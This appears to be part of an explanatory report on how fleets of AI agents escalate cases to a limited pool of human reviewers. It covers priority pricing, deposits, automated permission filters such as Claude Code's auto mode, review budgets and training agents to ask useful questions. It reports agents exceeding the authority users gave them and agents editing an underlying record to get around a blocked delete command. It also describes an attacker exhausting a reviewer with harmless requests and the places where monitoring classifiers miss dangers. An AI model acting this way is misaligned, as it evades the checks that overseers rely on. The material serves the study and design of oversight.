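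The rule needs the same after-the-fact judgments as a sender's record, and it doesn't give the agent knowledge it lacks. An agent that always reports 11%, the true share of urgent cases in the example, is honest on average but gives the reviewer no way to rank its cases.

### Charging for priority

Mendelson and Whang (1990), in *Optimal Incentive-Compatible Priority Pricing for the M/M/1 Queue*, derived prices for priority in a queue. Under these prices, users who choose their own request rates and priorities make the choices that are best for the system as a whole. As with Naor's toll, each user pays for the delay they cause others.

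In the example with two urgent and 16 routine cases, giving one more case priority makes routine cases wait a combined 26.7 minutes longer and urgent ones a combined 20 seconds longer. At the same harm per minute as before (1 unit for routine cases and 10 for urgent ones), the added harm is 26.7 + 3.3 = 30 units. Marking a case shortens its wait by 27 minutes, which is worth 270 units if the case is urgent but only 27 if it is routine. Agents therefore mark only urgent cases when the price of a mark is 30 units.

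The price of a mark has to rise as agents mark more cases. Once agents have marked half the routine cases, a mark saves 48.6 minutes, so a fixed price of 30 no longer deters anyone. Recalculating the price from the delay that a mark causes raises it to about 58, which is again more than a mark is worth for a routine case.

Prices work best under conditions that many fleets don't meet. *Price and Service Discrimination in Queuing Systems* shows that customers choose the right grade of service when all cases take equally long to handle and each customer sends a tiny share of them. A vendor whose agents send a third of the cases would be paying partly for delays to its own agents, and might mark too few cases as high priority. Whoever sets the prices also needs the right goal. *Priority Pricing in Queues with a Continuous Distribution of Customer Valuations* (2016) derives the price menus that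 maximise a service provider's revenue, whereas a fleet's owner wants to minimise the harm from delay.

### Refundable deposits

A price on escalation is the same for a genuine emergency as for a false one. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication*, Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash (2006) proposed an alternative for unwanted email called an attention bond. The recipient sets an amount that a stranger must put at risk to deliver a first message, and can keep the money if the message was a waste of time. They argue that taxes can stop valuable messages while letting harmful ones through, and that filters can block messages whose value to the sender exceeds the harm to the recipient.

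Suppose an agent in a fleet must deposit 40 units to mark a case urgent, and the reviewer returns the deposit unless the case proves routine. An agent that is 90% sure its case is urgent expects to lose 4 units. An agent that knows its case is routine, but hopes for a lenient decision one time in twenty, expects to lose 38, which is more than the 27 it would gain by marking. The deposit therefore mainly penalizes agents that knowingly misuse the mark. *Information Asymmetry and Thwarting Spam* (2004), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, showed that such a deposit can sometimes leave recipients better off than a free filter that never makes a mistake.

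The scheme depends on the reviewer's decisions. A tired reviewer may return every deposit because that is quicker than judging each case, and a reviewer who profits from deposits has a reason to keep them. Deposits can also deter useful warnings. An agent that sees a 10% chance of fraud in a large transfer should report it, but if it gets the deposit back only when the fraud is real, it expects to lose 36 units to protect someone else's money. The reviewer should return the deposit whenever the warning was reasonable given what the agent knew.

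### Bidding for a shared operator

In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator* (Costen, Gautier and colleagues, 2024), robots bid for help from one person whose skill and attention are unknown in advance. At each step, every robot works out its best plan as if the operator were always available. If that plan uses the operator at that step, the robot bids the expected value with the operator in control minus the expected value of acting alone. The highest bidder gets the operator, and the others continue alone. The system then updates its estimate of the operator's ability from the result.

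Such a bid is more useful than an urgency mark because it measures how much a person would improve the outcome. A robot with a serious problem that it can solve itself has no reason to bid. The robots also add a bonus for what the system would learn about the operator, which helps all of them later. In two simulated settings, this method did better than both Dahiya and colleagues' approach, which assumes the operator's success rate is known, and planning for all robots jointly under a time limit.

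The robots pay nothing for their bids, so agents from different vendors could all bid the maximum. A well-known remedy is to charge the winner the second-highest bid, which makes bidding what the help is worth the best strategy in a single auction. If help is worth 3 units to one agent and the others bid 10 and 6, that agent could win by bidding 11, but it would pay 10 and lose 7 units. In a queue, however, a losing agent can bid again a few minutes later, so the value of winning now depends on how much competition it expects next time.

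### Charges on an agent that has no money

A person who has to pay 30 dollars to jump a queue has less to spend on other things, but an agent told that it owes 30 units loses nothing unless that number affects its behaviour.

Training can make an agent respond to the charge by subtracting it from the agent's reward, so that the model learns to mark an escalation as a priority only when the benefit exceeds the charge. A charge introduced after training has no such effect. Stating the charge in the agent's instructions may lead the agent to mark fewer escalations, but nothing ensures that it will treat 60 units as twice as important as 30.

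A controller can link the price to an agent's use of priority marks without relying on what the model has learned. It can compare the agent's estimate of the benefit with the current price, refuse the mark if the benefit is smaller, and otherwise deduct the price from a limited balance. Without that limit, an agent could get the mark every time by claiming an enormous benefit. If the agents belong to different companies, the inbox can charge each company real money, which gives the company a reason to retrain or reconfigure its agents.

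Limited marks and sender records are easier to introduce because the inbox can enforce them whether or not the agents respond. An agent that keeps marking everything will run out of marks or lose its influence on the queue.

### What a useful message contains

A good message gives the reviewer the facts behind the claim of urgency: the decision needed, the deadline, whether the action is reversible, and what the agent will do if nobody answers. For example, an agent that has found a suspicious payment could write, "Should I release or hold the 40,000-euro transfer to this supplier? The bank sends it at 14:20 and probably can't recall it. If nobody answers by 14:15, I will hold it, which may mean a late fee."

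The default lowers the payment's priority, because a late answer that could otherwise cost 40,000 euros will probably cost only a late fee. The reviewer can therefore deal first with a smaller payment that the agent cannot hold.

With these details, the inbox can rank all cases by the expected loss if nobody answers in time, instead of letting each agent choose a label. Agents can still get the details wrong, but a false deadline is easier to catch than an exaggerated label because the reviewer or a program can check it against the bank's schedule. If the inbox treats cases with no deadline as able to wait, agents have a reason to include one when it exists.

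The message should also explain why the agent stopped. In Karnam and Joshi's system, "escalate" can mean that the model consistently finds a case uncertain, or that the system used up its allowance of model calls before any label was clearly ahead. The small allowances they tested show how this can mislead. By their formula, the system needs 72 calls to accept an answer at 95% confidence, even if the model gives the same answer every time. An allowance of 50 would therefore send every case to a clinician, however clear. A busy reviewer who knows that the allowance ran out can return the case for more calls, but a person has to decide a case that the model consistently finds uncertain, because more calls won't help.

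## Filters and fleet-wide escalation budgets

Even if every agent describes its cases honestly, a fleet can send a reviewer more cases than one person can answer. Triage determines which cases wait, but it doesn't increase the number the reviewer can answer. To keep the load below 1, the fleet's owner has to stop some cases from reaching a person. A filter is an automated check that settles cases without a reviewer. An escalation budget limits how much of the reviewers' attention an agent or a fleet may use in a period.

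### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, the filter that Anthropic built for Claude Code, sorts proposed actions into three tiers. Actions that only read or search run immediately, as does anything the user has specifically allowed. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can inspect them later through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, goes to a classifier.

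The classifier is a language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described the design. It first answers yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, it examines the same material again and reasons before answering. In Anthropic's tests on real sessions, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 cases in which agents had overstepped their instructions. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

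The classifier's input contains the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic removed the explanations so that an agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It removed the results because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on the overstepping cases. When Anthropic instead removed the user's messages too, leaving only the actions, the classifier blocked things that users had plainly requested.

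More than twenty default blocking rules cover irreversible destruction, sending data outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unknown code, and interfering with other people's work. For example, a user told an agent to cancel a job on a shared computing cluster, and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name. Auto mode would block the deletion because the job might belong to someone else. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. Users who want to take those actions have to run them personally or leave auto mode.

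When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route or asks the user, so the block usually doesn't go to a person. Claude Code goes back to requesting approval for each action only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If the agent is running unattended, the run ends instead.

### Fewer interruptions in real use

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article on three companies that use the filter, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At that rate, someone could run nine sessions and be interrupted as often as they used to be with one. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, typically runs three or four sessions at once.

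Anthropic's data gives some reassurance that agents don't do more damage during these longer stretches. Among flagged sessions, serious harm occurred in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Serious harm means harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, and auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested. Flagged sessions have more problems than most, so neither figure is the rate of harm in ordinary use.

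Some users keep manual approval for riskier work, which may explain part of the gap. Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks every action by hand when a session touches production systems, and Zhou switches back to manual approval before Claude comments on a colleague's code. A filter that handles routine commands leaves them time for this. At Gusto, the filter blocked at least one action in about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May, but this figure doesn't measure how often the blocks were correct.

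### False alarms at scale

An error rate that looks small for one agent can, across a fleet, use up a reviewer's whole day. Suppose a filter flags 1% of harmless actions and sends each flagged action to a person. A million harmless actions would produce 10,000 escalations, and a reviewer handling 25 cases an hour would need 400 hours to answer them.

Forty agents that each take 100 actions an hour reach a million actions in about 31 eight-hour shifts. If 1% of those actions trigger false alarms, a reviewer who can handle 200 cases a shift would receive 320 false alarms. At a rate of 0.4%, the fleet would produce 128 a shift.

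Suppose the fleet also attempts 1,000 dangerous actions for every million harmless ones. If auto mode's measured error rates applied to this fleet, its two stages would give these results:

| Filter | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions that run | Blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 85,000 | 934 | 66 | 1.1% |
| Both stages | 4,000 | 830 | 170 | 17% |

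If a perfectly careful person reviewed everything the first stage flagged, only 66 dangerous actions would get through. But 99 in every 100 of the flagged requests would be harmless, and people miss dangers when they are that rare. Adding a second automated stage before human review lets through 104 more dangerous actions and spares people 81,000 harmless requests.

Auto mode reduces the burden further by returning blocked actions to the agent, so a false alarm usually leads to a retry, not an escalation. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 800 actions in a session would be wrongly blocked about three times, well short of the 20 blocks that bring in a person. But nobody routinely checks whether the filter's decisions were correct.

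### Blind spots that the agent and the filter share

A filter built from the same kind of model as the agent may make the same mistakes. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, a user might ask an agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the agent might overwrite shared history to do so. If the agent and the filter both interpret the request too broadly, the filter won't stop the agent.

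The filter's miss rate on mistakes agents really make therefore matters more than its miss rate on dangerous actions in general. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping. Blind spots shared by the filter and the agents could explain the gap, but the two sets contain different kinds of action, and the set of real cases is small.

Every copy of a filter also has the same weaknesses, so a command that gets past one copy will probably get past the copies that check the other 39 agents. Ten human reviewers will overlook somewhat different things.

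*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the first independent test, found far more misses. Claude Code was given 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the instructions didn't specify what the agent could touch or how much risk it could take. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority went through. More than a third of the 253 were edits to project files, which the classifier never checks. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

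Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, and they attribute the difference between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the workload. They also tested the version available in April. Their result on file edits is harder to discount because it doesn't depend on the classifier's judgment. When the usual delete command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying record instead, which had the same effect and bypassed the check.

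Some blind spots come from missing information. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) lists this as one of three sources of error, with weak judgment and unclear rules about what the user has authorised. Apollo Research, a safety company that Anthropic worked with, inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. When Anthropic then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

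A more radical answer is to avoid using a model as the check. In *SARC*, a proposed architecture for controlling agents, Besanson (2026) calls any check that needs another language-model call "structurally suspect" because it is as unpredictable as the agent. Besanson prefers fixed rules about amounts, identities and destinations. A rule that stops every purchase order of 50,000 euros or more avoids the risk of misreading a sentence, but fixed rules can't determine whether a vague request covers a particular deletion. Nuro's engineers combine the two approaches by banning the most dangerous commands outright and letting the classifier judge the rest.

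### Quotas, pools and refilling allowances

Filters reduce the number of cases that need a person, but it takes a budget to limit that number. Suppose the reviewer can handle 200 cases in an eight-hour shift and the fleet's owner budgets for 160. The load is then 0.8, and the earlier formula gives an average answer time of 12 minutes.

The fleet has 40 agents and a budget of 160 reviews. Thirty of the agents have two cases each worth asking about, and the other ten have ten each, for a total of exactly 160. An equal quota gives every agent four reviews, so the thirty agents leave 60 reviews unused while the ten busy agents leave 60 worthwhile cases unasked. A common pool, from which any agent can draw, covers all 160 cases.

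Fixed limits have caused similar waste with AI spending. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026), an essay on the economics of managing agents, notes that users who hit a usage limit partway through an answer have paid for work they can't use. But pooling a budget is also risky. Colleagues told Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen that one student had accidentally used up a whole course's budget.

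One faulty agent can do the same to a reviewer. Suppose an agent gets stuck on a failed login and asks for help every minute. The pool is empty after two hours. By then, the other 39 agents have sent about 40 of their 158 worthwhile cases. A ceiling of 15 reviews per agent leaves 145 for the others. The ceiling is well above the ten reviews a busy agent needs, and the 40 ceilings add up to 600, more than the pool holds, so they don't divide it the way quotas do.

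An attacker may also drain an escalation pool deliberately. Turan simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones, with a reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it escalated 26%, the reviewer stayed alert until about 100 harmless actions, but by about 250 the attack succeeded 80% of the time. In this model, a ceiling of 15 requests would stop the stream before the reviewer tired, provided the agent couldn't act without an answer.

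Ceilings don't help when a single fault affects the whole fleet. If the login service fails for everyone, 40 agents can send 600 requests without any of them exceeding its limit. To protect against this, the owner might reserve 20 of the 160 reviews for defined emergencies and release what remains in the last hour. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends reserving capacity in computing services too, because retries add load just when a failure has reduced capacity. Other remedies include limiting how many requests may enter and adding random delays between retries.

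A refilling allowance limits how quickly agents can use the budget. For example, the fleet's allowance might gain 20 reviews an hour and hold at most 30. Agents could then send no more than 30 + 20t cases in any period of t hours, so they couldn't use the whole day's budget before ten o'clock. Over an eight-hour shift, they could send at most 190 cases, which the reviewer can handle. If a fault drained the allowance, another review would become available within three minutes. The stuck agent would still take about three quarters of each refill, so the fleet needs a ceiling as well.

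Giving each agent its own refilling allowance brings back the problem with quotas. At one review every two hours, each agent gets four per eight-hour shift, and busy agents can't use the reviews that quiet agents save.

### A price that rises as the budget runs out

A pool works well in the example because it has room for every worthwhile case. When a pool is too small for that, agents that happen to ask early use up reviews that agents with more at stake need. A price can prevent this by making each agent hold back its least valuable questions.

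Suppose the owner wants to divide B reviews among n agents. Let xᵢ be the number that agent i uses and Vᵢ(xᵢ) the loss that those reviews prevent. Each agent sends its most valuable cases first, so every further review prevents less. The problem is to maximise

V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + … + xₙ ≤ B.

The standard method attaches a multiplier λ to the limit and subtracts a charge for exceeding it:

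V₁(x₁) + … + Vₙ(xₙ) − λ(x₁ + … + xₙ − B)

Rearranging the terms gives

[V₁(x₁) − λx₁] + … + [Vₙ(xₙ) − λxₙ] + λB.

Each bracket involves only one agent, so once λ is known, every agent can decide alone by asking only when a review would prevent a loss greater than λ. The right λ is the one at which the agents together request B reviews, or zero if they would request fewer than B even at λ = 0. This λ is called the shadow price, and it measures how much more loss the fleet would avoid with one extra review. If some cases take longer than others, the budget should be in minutes, and each agent should multiply λ by the minutes its case needs.

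To compare the rules, we assign each case a value. Each of the thirty quiet agents has one case worth 8 units and one worth 3. Each busy agent has ten cases, worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The table shows the total loss that reviews prevent with the full budget and with half of it.

| Rule | Loss prevented with 160 reviews | Loss prevented with 80 reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Equal quotas, best cases first | 670 | 520 |
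| Common pool, first come, first served | 880 | 440 |
| Common pool with a price | 880 | 640 |

With 160 reviews, the price is zero, so the pool works without one. With 80, a price of 5.5 leads each quiet agent to send one case and each busy agent to send five. Without that price, the pool does worse than quotas, because it reviews a random half of the cases, while quotas make each agent choose which cases to send.

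*Minimal Oversight* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about quotas. It compares review to water-filling, an engineering method that divides a transmitter's power among channels based on where it does the most good. Spreading reviews evenly would use some of them on agents already doing well.

Nobody knows the right price in advance, but the inbox can find it with a simple rule:

new price = max(0, old price + step × (reviews used − reviews budgeted))

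Suppose the budget is ten reviews an hour, the threshold for escalating a case is 5.5, and the threshold moves by a step of 0.2 for each review over or under budget. If agents use 16 reviews in an hour, the threshold rises by 1.2 to 6.7, and they no longer escalate cases worth 6. If they use seven in the next hour, it falls to 6.1. A large step makes the threshold swing between extremes, and a small one leaves it too low for hours after a surge. Agents may also postpone questions until the threshold drops, which is useful if the questions can wait.

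This price depends on how many reviews remain, while the marginal cost in Saketos and colleagues' rule depends on the length of the queue. Late in a shift, the queue may be short and the budget nearly gone. An agent should add the price and the marginal cost, since its question both delays other cases and uses up a review.

The price also depends on agents' estimates of what a review is worth. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe experiments on dividing money among agents that work on different parts of a project. Language models could predict which tasks needed more resources but were less good at using those predictions to divide a budget. Projects kept more of their quality when a model estimated the benefit of spending on each task and an ordinary algorithm divided the budget. The advantage grew as the budget got tighter and the projects got harder. An inbox could work the same way, with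 agents estimating the benefit of each review and the inbox comparing those estimates with the price.

### True alarms when the budget is spent

The most serious danger of a budget is that it blocks the most important warning. Suppose an agent has used all fifteen of its reviews by three o'clock and notices a fraudulent transfer of 40,000 euros at four. A strict ceiling would prevent it from alerting the reviewer.

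Removing the budget wouldn't ensure that the warning gets proper attention, because it might wait for hours in a queue and the reviewer might have stopped reading carefully. The budget still needs a way to let true alarms through, and there are several.

The owner can exempt some kinds of case from every limit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lets automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions but keeps human review for actions that are irreversible, novel or likely to have a large impact. Exemptions work best when they depend on facts the inbox can check, such as the size of a payment. If agents can exempt a case just by calling it an emergency, the label will lose its meaning, as urgent marks do. Exempt cases also take up the reviewer's time, so if 20 arrive in a typical shift, the owner should plan on 140 ordinary reviews instead of 160.

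A price on escalations lets a serious warning through without a special category. A one-in-ten chance of losing 40,000 euros is an expected loss of 4,000 euros, which would exceed any price that ordinary questions could produce. Under a ceiling, that warning counts the same as a question about chart style. But under a price, an agent will stay silent if it badly underestimates the danger or counts only losses to its own task. Fixed exemptions are safer in those cases because they don't depend on the agent's estimate.

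A reserve covers alarms that nobody foresaw. Its size depends on both the average number of alarms and how much that number varies. If alarms arrive at random and average three per shift, a reserve of three falls short in 35% of shifts, a reserve of six in about 3%, and a reserve of eight in 0.4%. False alarms use the reserve too, so a fleet in which nine out of ten alarms are false needs a far larger one.

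The inbox can also keep a list of every escalation that the budget blocked. Storing them takes none of the reviewer's attention, and someone can read a sample the next morning to check whether the limits are stopping the wrong cases.

### What an agent should do when nobody answers

An agent that gets no answer can stop, take a reversible default action or work on something else. It shouldn't treat silence as approval. Besanson points out that if actions go ahead whenever reviewers are unavailable, human oversight disappears when the load is highest.

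*SARC* requires the system to treat an action as denied if nobody can answer while it is still reversible. In its example, an order of 50,000 euros or more waits up to ten minutes for a purchasing manager and then lapses. Besanson concludes that a company can't set an escalation rule separately from its staffing. If the average wait is longer than the time available, the company has to add reviewers, escalate earlier or ban the action.

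An average response time within the limit isn't enough, however. At a load of 0.8, answers take 12 minutes on average and 43% of cases wait longer than ten minutes. Even at a load of 0.52, where the average is five minutes, 14% of orders would lapse only because the answer was late. The owner should check the share of cases that miss the deadline, and may need to give those orders priority.

Stopping is right when acting would be irreversible and waiting does little harm, as with deleting a table that might still be in use. It can be wrong when stopping itself does harm. The Waymo cars that stood at dark intersections were following a cautious rule, but they blocked traffic. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records may leave them split between two systems.

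A reversible default is better there. The agent can hold a payment, save an email as a draft, or finish copying the records and leave the originals in place. The owner should choose these defaults in advance for each kind of action, because an agent that picks one under pressure may misjudge what it can undo.

An agent waiting for an answer can reasonably continue with any part of the task that doesn't depend on it. It should leave one question open and update it instead of sending a new one every few minutes. Forty agents that each repeat a question every ten minutes would send 240 requests an hour to someone who can handle 25.

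### Matching the fleet to the people available

Escalation rules can also depend on the time of day. OpenTable, the restaurant booking company, uses an AI agent to answer diners' questions. According to *OpenTable dishes out faster restaurant and diner help with Agentforce*, a customer story from Salesforce, which sells the agent, conversations that need live support go straight to an employee during business hours. At other times, the agent takes the diner's name and email address and opens a case for the next day. Because the rule depends on the time and not on the length of the queue, it is easy to predict, and the agent can tell diners what to expect.

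Deferred cases still need someone's time, so the day shift's budget has to include those that arrive overnight. Suppose a fleet collects five cases an hour during the 16 hours when nobody is on duty, leaving 80 in the morning. If another 160 arrive during the day and the one person on duty can handle 200, the backlog grows by 40 every day.

The most direct limit is on the number of agents. The owner can calculate it as

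agents = capacity × target load / escalations per agent per hour.

With a capacity of 25 escalations an hour, a target load of 0.8 and one escalation per agent every two hours, the fleet can have 40 agents. Osmani borrows backpressure from software engineering, where a producer slows down when the consumer can't keep up. In a fleet, that means launching no new agents while finished work is waiting for review. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and level of risk. Above that limit, the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

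Without such a limit, a better filter may reduce the reviewer's workload only temporarily. If it halves each agent's escalations, the formula allows 80 agents, and a company that launches them is back to 160 reviews a shift. The company gets twice as much work done with the same number of reviews, which may be a good outcome, but the filter's misses also double.

Adding reviewers raises the limit itself. *Joint Optimization of Human Headcount and Stochastic AI Resource Capacity* (2026) notes that more reviewers let a company safely use more of what its AI produces, but salaries and AI spending come out of the same budget. The shadow price helps with this choice because it gives the value of one more review, but it overstates the value of many more. With 80 reviews in the earlier example, the next one prevents a loss of 5. Another 80 would be worth 240, rather than the 400 found by multiplying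 80 by 5, because the most valuable cases already get an answer.

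## Training agents to take the rest of the fleet into account

Filters, budgets and prices act on the escalations that agents send, while training can change which ones they send. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the model's behaviour shifts towards whatever scored well. If the reward covers only the agent's own task, the agent can't learn that its questions delay 35 others.

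Research on training agents to ask questions has mostly studied one agent with one user. It is still the natural starting point, because an agent must be able to tell useful questions from useless ones before it can ration them sensibly.

### Learning to ask useful questions

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five essential facts in each of 300 database and software tasks. Agents could get a fact by asking a tool for it. With every fact supplied, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When it had to decide what to ask, it solved 39%, the best result among four models. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the missing facts, while nearly two thirds of Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions were useless.

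Some remedies need no training. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) separated noticing gaps in the instructions from writing the code. Their multi-agent system solved 69.4% of software tasks that lacked details, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that this approach still often fails to ask necessary questions.

In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model estimates how much an answer would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty per question, and asks only if the result is positive. In one test, a correct medical diagnosis was worth 10 units and a correct guess in an animal game was worth 1. A question that raises the chance of being right by ten percentage points is therefore worth 1 unit in the diagnosis and 0.1 in the game. If the penalty is 0.2, the model should ask the question only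 in the diagnosis.

Dong and colleagues measured the value of the final decisions minus a penalty for each question asked. With a penalty of 0.05, their method scored 5.01 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the best of the tuned alternatives scored 3.65. At 0.10, their method scored 1.38 and an alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20, it scored −0.96, which is worse than the 0 it would have scored by never asking. This is a serious weakness for a fleet, because the penalty for a question is highest when the reviewer is busiest.

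Trinh and colleagues changed the model itself, training Qwen3 32B, an open model, to ask useful questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a missing fact, lost 0.1 for each useless or repeated one, and received a final bonus equal to the share of missing facts it had found. On new tasks, the trained model asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions about software, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about noticing gaps. However, each test set had only 30 tasks.

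*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) trained a small model that only writes questions, which a user answers before another agent starts coding. The model's reward averages four scores for whether the questions avoid what the task already states, whether they are varied and specific to the task, whether the user could answer them, and whether that kind of information tends to affect success. The coding agent solved 36.8% of tasks with an average of 3.0 questions from this model, compared with 35.6% and 5.1 questions when GPT-5 wrote them. Without the score for answerability, success fell to 24.4%, only slightly above the 22.4% achieved with no questions.

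Two other methods reward agents for asking questions that gain information. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* rewards questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) measures the information gained with a frozen model, so that the measure doesn't change as the agent learns.

The rewards that Trinh and Vijayvargiya used penalise poor questions but not useful ones, however long the queue is. An agent could score perfectly under either reward and still overload a shared reviewer.

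### Fixed charges and charges that follow the load

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) penalized agents for demanding effort from the user. An agent earned a reward for completing the task, but lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one the user would have to investigate. It gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy. Without these adjustments, the agents asked more and more burdensome questions as training went on. With them, 76% of sessions on software tasks demanded little effort from the user, compared with 38% without, and the task score was slightly higher.

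A fixed penalty for each question is simple to add to a fleet's training, but the right size depends on the load. In the earlier example of a reviewer who can handle 20 cases an hour, one more question delays the others by a total of six minutes in a fleet of 20 agents and 4.5 hours in a fleet of 36. A penalty based on the six-minute delay would be 45 times too small for the larger fleet.

Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, made the charge part of the model's input. The reward is

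accuracy − α × clarifying questions − β × words in the answer

where accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and the model reads α and β before it responds. If a question would raise expected accuracy by 20 points, the model should ask it when α is 10. When α is 30, it should guess or list several possible answers.

For each ambiguous query, the researchers sampled many conversations and trained the model on the course of action that did best on average across the query's possible meanings. One query, about how many national basketball championships Louisville had won, didn't specify the men's or women's team. Averaging prevents a lucky guess about the team from looking as good as asking which team the user meant.

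The trained model adjusted its behaviour to the charges, including ones it hadn't seen in training. Models that only read about the charges in their instructions failed to adjust properly, even when they reasoned step by step. So an inbox that posts a charge will probably have little effect on agents that haven't learned to respond to one.

A fleet could use this method by raising α as the queue grows, without retraining the model each time. Berant and colleagues didn't test that. Their penalties represented one user's preferences, and their tasks were factual and financial questions, with no long-running work.

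None of these studies trains a language-model agent on the load of a reviewer it shares with other agents. The closest work, Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy, directs several agents from outside without changing the models. The remaining reward designs come mostly from research on other kinds of learning agents, so their value for escalation can still only be inferred.

### Rewarding an agent for its effect on the fleet

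One way to make an agent take into account the delay it causes is to give every agent the whole fleet's result as its reward. A question that saves its sender an hour but delays the others by 4.5 hours then lowers the sender's reward too.

The weakness of this team reward is noise. If the results of 36 agents vary independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the total is 36 times that of a single agent's result, so detecting the effect of one agent's question takes about 36 times as many attempts. An agent may ask a pointless question on a day when the others happen to do well, and the training will reinforce asking it.

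David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, then at NASA, developed a remedy around 2000 that researchers now call the difference reward. They applied it to congestion problems such as routing traffic through a data network. Each agent receives

difference reward = fleet's result − fleet's result without that agent's action

where everything the other agents did stays the same in both terms. The second term doesn't depend on what the agent does, so the agent can raise its own reward only by raising the fleet's result. Most of the noise from unrelated tasks also cancels out.

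Suppose agents A, B and C each send a question at nine o'clock, and the reviewer needs ten minutes for each and answers them in that order. An answer saves A 15 minutes of work and saves B and C 60 minutes each. The agents wait 10, 20 and 30 minutes, so the fleet gains 5 + 40 + 30 = 75 minutes. If A hadn't asked, B and C would have waited 10 and 20 minutes, and the fleet would have gained 50 + 40 = 90.

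| Agent | Own gain after waiting | Delay it causes the others | Fleet's result without its question | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 20 | 90 | −15 |
| B | 40 | 10 | 45 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 0 | 45 | 30 |

In every row, the difference reward equals the agent's own gain minus the delay it causes the others. Each agent's reward therefore accounts for exactly the congestion that agent causes, without anyone having to calculate a price. Agent A learns not to ask, although asking would have gained it five minutes.

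The difference reward also treats warnings correctly. Suppose A instead sends a warning that saves another agent 100 minutes of work and does nothing for A's own task. If the warning delays B and C by 20 minutes in total, A's difference reward is 80. If A were rewarded only for its own task, minus a fixed penalty of 20, it would lose 20 and learn not to send such warnings.

It is hard to compute how the fleet would have done without a given agent's question. Rerunning the whole fleet once for each agent, with that agent's question removed, would take 36 extra runs of 36 agents each. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that even one full run of a coding agent per set of questions took too much computation for training. Replaying only the queue takes much less. A program can delete one question from the log and recalculate when the reviewer would have answered the rest, leaving the agents' other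 actions as they were. This captures the delay well, but someone still has to estimate the value of the answer to the deleted question.

### Learning the charge from a capacity limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, developers set a limit on how often an agent can ask for help, and the penalty for asking is adjusted during training to meet that limit. In *Pareto-Dominant Clarification*, Rajput and Vogelstein (2026) trained a small coding model to pass as many tests as possible while asking no more than d questions per task on average. After each batch of tasks, they raised the penalty by 0.1 times the amount by which the average exceeded d, or lowered it by 0.1 times the amount by which the average fell below d. If d is 0.5 and the model averages 0.86 questions, the penalty rises by 0.036. The same kind of rule can set an inbox's charge for reviews. The penalty is again a shadow price,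 but here it affects what the model learns.

The researchers counted each request for information separately, so the model couldn't reduce the penalty by packing several into one message. The table gives results on 417 programming problems with deliberately flawed descriptions. Pairs of scores come from two training runs.

| Budget per task | Questions asked | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.86 | 69.0% |
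| 0.5 | 0.45 | 68.3%, 71.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 | 74.8%, 76.1% |
| 1.0 | 0.86 (better run) | 76.4%, 77.8% |

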